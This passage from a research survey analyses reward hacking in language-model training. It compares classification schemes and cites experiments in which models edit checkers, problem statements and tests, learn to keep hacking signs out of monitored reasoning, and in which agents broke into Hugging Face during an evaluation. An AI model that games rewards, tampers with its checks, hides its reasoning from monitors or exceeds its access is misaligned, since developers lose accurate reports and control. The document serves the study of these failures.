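In the first task, the limit is between 909 and 1,472 words, depending on the model. Yan and Hewitt set it so that only about one in ten responses would exceed it before training. For any properly formatted response, either the training reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, or the reverse. This looks like a weight with the wrong sign, but it is a misweighting only in form, because the designers do not want extra length at all. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count the training reward as a proxy, because it correlates negatively with the true reward. The length bias that the task imitates is milder,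 since a reward model that overvalues length can still reward quality.

The second task replaces the goal. The language model acts as a judge and divides one point between a response from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. If it gives the Gemini response a share $p$, the rewards are

$$R=1-|p-0.5|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde R=1-|p-0.9|$$

A judge that starts at $p=0.3$ improves on both rewards until $p$ reaches 0.5. Between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, it loses as much true reward as it gains in proxy reward, and it ends with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. The researchers picked pairs that people had rated equally, so a fixed preference for one model family amounts to a different goal. The error would be an ontological mismatch if the family's name were a measure of quality.

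The coding task is meant to imitate incomplete tests, but it goes further than a plain scope error. A verifier that ran only five of the ten tests would give full reward to some wrong code, but it would still give full reward to correct code. Yan and Hewitt's reward gives 0 to code that passes all ten tests, so training pushes the model away from correct solutions.

Some evaluations also reward the opposite of the intended behavior. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. These contradictions make hacking easy to count, but they poorly represent the mistakes designers make by accident.

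### Reward tampering

A language model can tamper with its reward if it has access to the scorer or the scorer's inputs. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment in which a language model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the problem statement and the program that checks the answer.

Let $V$ be the original checker, $x$ the original problem and $y$ the answer, and let $V'$ and $x'$ be the versions that exist when the model has finished. Leaving aside a small formatting term, the rewards are

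$$R=V(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde R=V'(x',y)$$

The two rewards agree as long as the model doesn't alter the checker or the problem. The checker measures the right property of the whole answer, so a designer who inspected it would find no wrong weight, wrong measure or missing area to correct. To prevent tampering, the designer has to stop the model from changing the checker or its inputs.

This could still be called an ontological mismatch, like the sprinkler in the tomato gridworld, but that label suggests replacing the measure, even though it worked until the model interfered with it. Wang and colleagues instead put tampering, along with the rewriting of tests, in a separate class of exploits that act on the environment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, likewise distinguish gaming a training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the training environment.

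The same pair of rewards led to different kinds of tampering. One 3-billion-parameter model changed the problem in all of its hacked runs, while a 7-billion-parameter model almost always changed the checker. The larger model had first learned from worked examples, a few of which cheated, so Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had picked up a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat.

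Deng and colleagues also note that researchers have documented models interfering with tests during the training of production models. They cite an August 2026 post by Anthropic reporting that such loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. They also mention that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Because this happened during an evaluation rather than a training run, it does not show what a training reward had taught the agents.

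### How suddenly hacking begins

Most of the evidence on onset comes from tracking a single model through training, whereas Pan and colleagues mainly compared finished agents of different sizes. The evidence on onset is also largely about tampering, which is outside the three types of misspecification.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy, and only two learned to hack. They then gave the resistant models about 15,600 worked examples before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of these examples cheated, and they stayed in the set because the researchers kept every example that passed the checker. Hacking was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but several models learned it within 100 steps, and two of them hacked in more than 96 percent of cases in the final evaluation. Others were slower, and Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack. The rewards were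 the same throughout, so the type of error could not have predicted these differences.

A separate experiment with three smaller models kept the number of worked examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Hacking began earlier with 10 or 20 percent than with 5 percent.

Test tampering need not rise steadily during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes three phases in training on coding problems. For about the first ten steps, the models often tried to tamper with the tests but mostly failed. They then turned to solving the problems, and from about step 25 they returned to tampering and succeeded. Both models in the study followed this pattern in all five runs. Someone who checked only the middle phase might have concluded that the tampering had stopped for good.

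Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, studied reward hacking in production training environments. Deng and colleagues cite it as one of several works in which reinforcement learning finds rare hacks and rapidly amplifies them. Rapid amplification could mean either a sharp transition or a fast, smooth rise.

Their own study, with 325 training runs, is the largest of these. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. Onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and even between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five more with the same settings, the average error was 23.5 percent. A higher rate of hacking before training did not necessarily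 mean an earlier onset.

More attempts per problem could make hacking become common earlier, probably because the model is then more likely to find a rare hack by chance. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking, possibly because the hard problems then come together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks. These results show when hacking becomes common but not how steeply it rises, since a slow climb and a jump can both pass 50 percent at the same step.

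Moya and colleagues show mathematically how hacking can reinforce itself. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers then make up $p(1-q)$ of all answers. If $p$ rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while $q$ rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the reward rises by 10 percentage points, but the share of correct answers falls from 54 to 49 percent.

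In an idealised model of training without random noise, the balance between hacks and correct answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\,(L+qB)$$

$L$, which can be positive or negative, measures whether an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. $B$, which is never negative, measures how much the parameter changes that make hacks more likely differ from those that make correct answers more likely. If $L=-0.2$ and $B=1$, hacking dies out when it starts below 20 percent of accepted answers and grows when it starts above that, so small early differences could lead to very different results. $L$ and $B$ change as the model learns, so there may be no fixed threshold.

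They also prove that a developer cannot tell from records of the answers and their rewards alone whether any accepted answers are wrong. The developer has to check some answers independently. In experiments that included a language model, a correction based on these checks reduced hacking and increased correctness.

### Different errors on the same task

None of these studies varies the three types while holding the task fixed. Egashira and colleagues come closest. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and introduced different errors into an otherwise exact verifier. With the exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 percent. They do not classify the errors by the three types, so the labels in the middle column are this report's rough attempt to do so.

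| Verifier error | Nearest type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Arguably a scope error | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Ontological mismatch | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Added term, outside the three types | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Added term, outside the three types | Accuracy collapses to near zero |

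The first error did little lasting harm because the models could switch to a format that the verifier recognised. Unlike the scope error in the traffic example, it did not reward moving the problem elsewhere.

The last two errors have the same form but different results. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly sound calculations, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code and then invented its output. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded behaviour occurs before training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. Collapse occurred when the behaviour was common and answers containing it tended to be worse. Both properties depend on the starting model as well as the verifier.

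The amount of error in the verifier did not reliably predict how well training went either. In one version, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one in either direction. Removing half of this range, so that the verifier accepted errors in only one direction, reduced its mistakes at first but made training worse, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

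*Wrong the Same Way* varies another factor that the types ignore, the number of problems for which a verifier accepts the same wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate was constant. When that answer was different for every problem, wrong answers made up 2.5 percent of accepted answers after training. When it was the same for all 64, they made up 16 percent on average, compared with about 13 percent before training. The ten runs with a shared answer ranged from 2 to 56 percent.

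The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning on one affects the others. Training on a problem where the wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer mattered.

Deng and colleagues used two loopholes with the same pool of coding problems. In one, code could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the problem statement, which is a scope error. In the other, the model could tamper with the tests. The two versions are not a direct comparison of a scope error with tampering, because only the scope-error instructions asked for the most minimal code, which may itself have encouraged shortcuts. The study also has 305 runs with the tampering loophole and only 20 with the other, and it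 does not compare how sharply hacking rose in each.

Its count of hacks also leaves out some cases of the scope error, because code counts as a hack only if it passes every visible example and fails every hidden test. The leap-year program that recognises only 2024 would not count, because it would pass any hidden test of an ordinary year.

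## Classifications made for language models

In the verifier experiments, the damage often depended on the starting model and on how common a bad answer was before training, two factors that the three types leave out. Three works from 2026 sort reward failures by other criteria. Wang and colleagues sort them by what the model exploits. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, sorts errors by their effect on training. Dharna and colleagues sort failures by whether the fault lies in the reward or in the environment around it.

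### What the model exploits

Wang and colleagues' survey, from April 2026, builds its classification on a "proxy compression hypothesis". Designers care about many features of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. If $z$ stands for all of these features, the true reward $R$ and the proxy $\tilde R$ are

$$R(x,y)=f(z;x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde R(x,y)=C(z;x,y)$$

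where $C$ loses some of the distinctions that $f$ makes. Responses of different quality can then receive the same score.

Suppose a correct maths answer is worth 1 with valid reasoning and 0.3 with invented reasoning, while a wrong answer is worth 0. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives every correct answer 1. On a hard problem, careful derivation gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, and guessing from familiar patterns gives it 60 percent. A model that switches from derivation to guessing raises its average proxy reward from 0.40 to 0.60 and lowers its average true reward from 0.40 to 0.18.

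The hypothesis adds two forces to compression, optimisation and co-adaptation. Optimisation pushes the model towards responses that score well and are easy to produce. In co-adaptation, developers repair the evaluator and the model adapts to the repair. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. When they made the monitor part of the training signal, models could learn to keep those signs out of their reasoning and continue hacking.

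"Compression" is an imperfect name for some of the errors Wang and colleagues have in mind. The true reward in their notation is also a single number, so scoring a response with one number need not lose anything that matters. A reward model with a length bias takes length into account but gives it too much credit. Wang and colleagues also describe the reward model as weighting aspects of quality imperfectly, which is close to misweighting.

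They divide reward hacking into four levels:

| Level | What the model exploits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to score well | Padding, flattery, attractive formatting |
| Representation | Shortcuts that score as well as real work | Invented reasoning, memorised solution patterns |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of a reward model, judge or verifier | Text that manipulates a judge, concealed errors |
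| Environment | Tests, tools, logs and other channels of observation | Rewritten tests, altered records |

The levels overlap. Wang and colleagues put sycophancy at the feature level, but they also describe a deeper form at the representation level, in which a model argues for the user's beliefs and leaves out the evidence against them.

They also present hacking as escalating through the levels as models become more capable, but the evidence is mixed. They cite a study by Denison and colleagues in which training on easy forms of gaming made later interference with the reward more likely. This shows that one kind of hacking can lead to another, but not that a model must be highly capable to reach the environment level. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a model with only 3 billion parameters learned to edit the problem statement. Feature-level hacking doesn't necessarily fade in larger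 models either. Wang and colleagues report a test of 12 models in which sycophantic biases grew with model capacity.

### What the error does to training

Shang and colleagues, also writing in April 2026, start from the observation that a wrong reward matters only through its effect on learning. They analyse a model that answers a single prompt by choosing from a finite list of outputs. Each output $y$ has a score $s_y$, and the policy chooses it with probability

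$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s_{y'}}}$$

Training follows the exact gradient of the average proxy reward $V$ in very small steps. In the simplest version, where learning about one output does not directly change another's score, each score changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\left(\tilde R(y)-V\right)$$

An output's score rises if its reward is above the current average, but the gain is multiplied by the output's probability. A common output with a fairly good reward can therefore gain more than a rare output with the best reward.

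In the main theorem, one output is best, another is mediocre but better than the starting average, and the rest are bad. Under the true reward, training first concentrates the policy on the mediocre output, where learning almost stops. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest reward, the policy moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues call this error beneficial and prove that it can shorten training by more than any chosen amount, provided that the best output starts out rare enough.

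The paper's demonstration uses true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The starting probabilities below are invented to go with them. The "push" is the initial rate of change of each score. The proxy matches the true reward except that it gives the mediocre output −1.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Push when training on true reward | Push when training on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.003 | +0.020 |
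| Mediocre | 93% | 0.8 | +0.099 | −0.019 |
| Bad | 6% | −1 | −0.102 | −0.001 |

With the true reward, the mediocre output's score initially rises 32 times as fast as the best output's. In a rough numerical solution, the best output's probability falls to about 0.13 percent before recovering, and takes more than 100 times as long to reach 90 percent as with the proxy. The theorem's conditions are much stricter than those in this example. With these rewards, they require the best output to start with a probability below about one in a million.

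In the same calculation, training on the proxy lowers the average true reward from 0.69 to about 0.55 before the benefit appears, because the bad output first gains some of the probability that the mediocre one loses. A developer who checked at that point would conclude that the error was harmful, which would be correct if training were about to end.

The effect of rewarding a mediocre output also depends on how similar it is to the best one. If the two are similar enough, the reward can help the policy find the best output. If learning the mediocre output makes the best one less likely, the delay grows and the policy may never reach it.

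Shang and colleagues call reward errors benign if they hardly affect the outcome. One kind gives an output the wrong reward, but the reward stays below the starting average, so training generally still makes the output less likely. This is usually harmless unless the output is one of the best. The other kind affects only outputs that the starting model is very unlikely to produce.

Their guarantee for rare outputs weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose the proxy is wrong by at most 1, and the designer wants the probability of any set of outputs after training on the proxy to be within one percentage point of its probability after training on the true reward. In the simplest version of the model, the guarantee holds if the affected outputs start with a combined probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below about four in 100 billion for two units.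 The runs in the example last at least 30 units. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more common errors may also be safe. But rare hacks can still spread, as they did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

Harmful errors include the familiar case of a bad output scoring higher than the best one. Shang and colleagues add that a bad output scoring between the starting average and the best output can also delay learning if it is initially more common than the best output. This resembles the collapse in Li and colleagues' maths experiments, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards also contributed there.

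### Tests of the training-based classification

Shang and colleagues tested whether this view of errors helps developers choose a reward model. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response highest. The researchers' "harm-aware" version ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the average for the language model's own responses.

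They trained four language models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, using each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model supplied the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted which reward model would produce the largest improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on rare responses were probably not the main reason that ordinary accuracy predicted poorly.

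A second experiment examined partial credit. Qwen3-1.7B had to write responses that satisfied two constraints, one of which might be to start with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 points for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 point only if both were satisfied. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work.

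In some cases with very different starting rates, however, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite a study in which models that almost never produced a fully correct answer did better when training began with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards.

These results complicate one remedy in Wang and colleagues' survey, which recommends reducing compression with more detailed rewards, such as separate scores for different aspects of a response or for each step. Partial credit is more detailed than all-or-nothing credit, but in this experiment it rewarded responses that satisfied only one constraint, and the designers wanted only responses that satisfied both.

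### Whether to fix the reward or the environment

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, collects 26 anecdotes from several branches of machine learning. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two broad categories. If the reward signal is flawed, the agent follows the scoring rules but misses the underlying goal, and the designer generally has to change the reward. If the environment is too loosely constrained, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent finds a bug or a missing rule, and the designer usually has to change the environment. They write that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints together define a task.

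Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward flaws from environmental weaknesses, and two experiments with the video game StarCraft II illustrate the difference. In one, agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again, which Dharna and colleagues treat as a reward flaw. In the other, agents left the area in which the training software controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could not intervene, and Dharna and colleagues count the case as an environmental weakness. They say they would have counted it as a reward flaw if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.

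A case from a game of hide-and-seek is just as hard to classify. Agents that were supposed to hide picked up a wall and ran away with it across an endless playing area. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for going too far outside the area. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an environmental weakness, but acknowledge that it could have gone in the other group.

In both cases, the category depends on which repair the researchers chose, so a designer cannot use it to choose a repair. The distinction is still a useful reminder that changing the reward is not the only option.

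### Four cases under four classifications

The table applies these schemes to four cases from the discussion of language-model training. Most entries are judgements, since none of the works classifies all four cases.

| Case | Type under the 2022 scheme | What the model exploits (Wang and colleagues) | Effect on training (Shang and colleagues) | Where the fault lies (Dharna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
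| GPT-4o update | Any of the three | Features, possibly representations | Harmful, if flattering replies outscored better ones | Reward |
| Length bias | Misweighting, if length has some value | Features | Harmful if padded answers are common and score above average, often benign if they are rare or score below it | Reward |
| Incomplete tests | Scope error or ontological mismatch | Representations or the evaluator | Harmful if faulty code that passes is common | Reward |
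| Reward tampering | None, or loosely an ontological mismatch | Environment | Harmful once the model tampers often enough to learn from it | Environment |

Shang and colleagues' list leaves out a case that arises with incomplete tests. In their two harmful errors, a bad output earns either more reward than the best output or less, but a faulty program that passes every test earns exactly as much as a correct one. Their equation still applies to this case. If the model initially writes a faulty leap-year program 20 percent of the time and a correct one 5 percent of the time, and both earn full reward, the faulty program's score rises four times as fast, and nothing in the reward later corrects this.

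Tampering fits their model less naturally, because the model assigns a fixed reward to each output. An analyst can still treat a whole run, including any changes to the checker, as one output. The equation then describes how tampering spreads, but not how the agent gained access to the checker.

### Origin, harm and repair

Wang and colleagues' scheme is the most specific about where an error enters. It distinguishes between surface traits that a reward model overvalues, weaknesses in a judge and access to the tests, while Dharna and colleagues have only two categories and the 2022 types are based only on a comparison of the two reward functions. Wang and colleagues also suggest that length bias arises because people find complex answers hard to assess and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, which the reward model then learns. But "feature level" describes the trait that the model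 exploits, not the designer's mistake. In the GPT-4o case, the label would fit whether the cause was biased user ratings, too much weight on good ratings or a reward model that generalised badly.

Shang and colleagues' approach is the best for predicting harm because it includes the starting model and the way it learns. Consistent with this, the effect of an error in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with decimal arithmetic depended on how the model answered before training. However, applying Shang and colleagues' scheme in advance requires an estimate of the true reward, and the weak correlations in their tests show that their simplified measure leaves out a lot. Neither Wang and colleagues' levels nor Dharna and colleagues' two categories specify when an error will lower true reward.

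The most useful scheme for choosing a repair depends on the case. For tampering, the right repair is to protect the checker, which follows from Dharna and colleagues' distinction but not readily from the 2022 types. The 2022 types are more useful for length bias and incomplete tests, because they suggest changing the weight on length or testing more inputs, while the distinction suggests only "fix the reward". Wang and colleagues organise repairs by the three forces in their hypothesis rather than by the four levels. They recommend more detailed rewards to reduce compression, limits on how far the policy moves to control optimisation, and regular updates to the evaluator to counter co-adaptation. A developer can apply any of these at several levels, so identifying the level does not settle which to use.

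The problem in one of Dharna and colleagues' anecdotes was fixed differently, by changing what the evaluator could see. Pourcel and colleagues had one language model write programming puzzles while another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The writer began adding comments listing skills its code did not use, and the labeller labelled the puzzles accordingly. The researchers solved this by showing the labeller only the code, and did not need to change the weights, the list of skills or the coverage of the labels.
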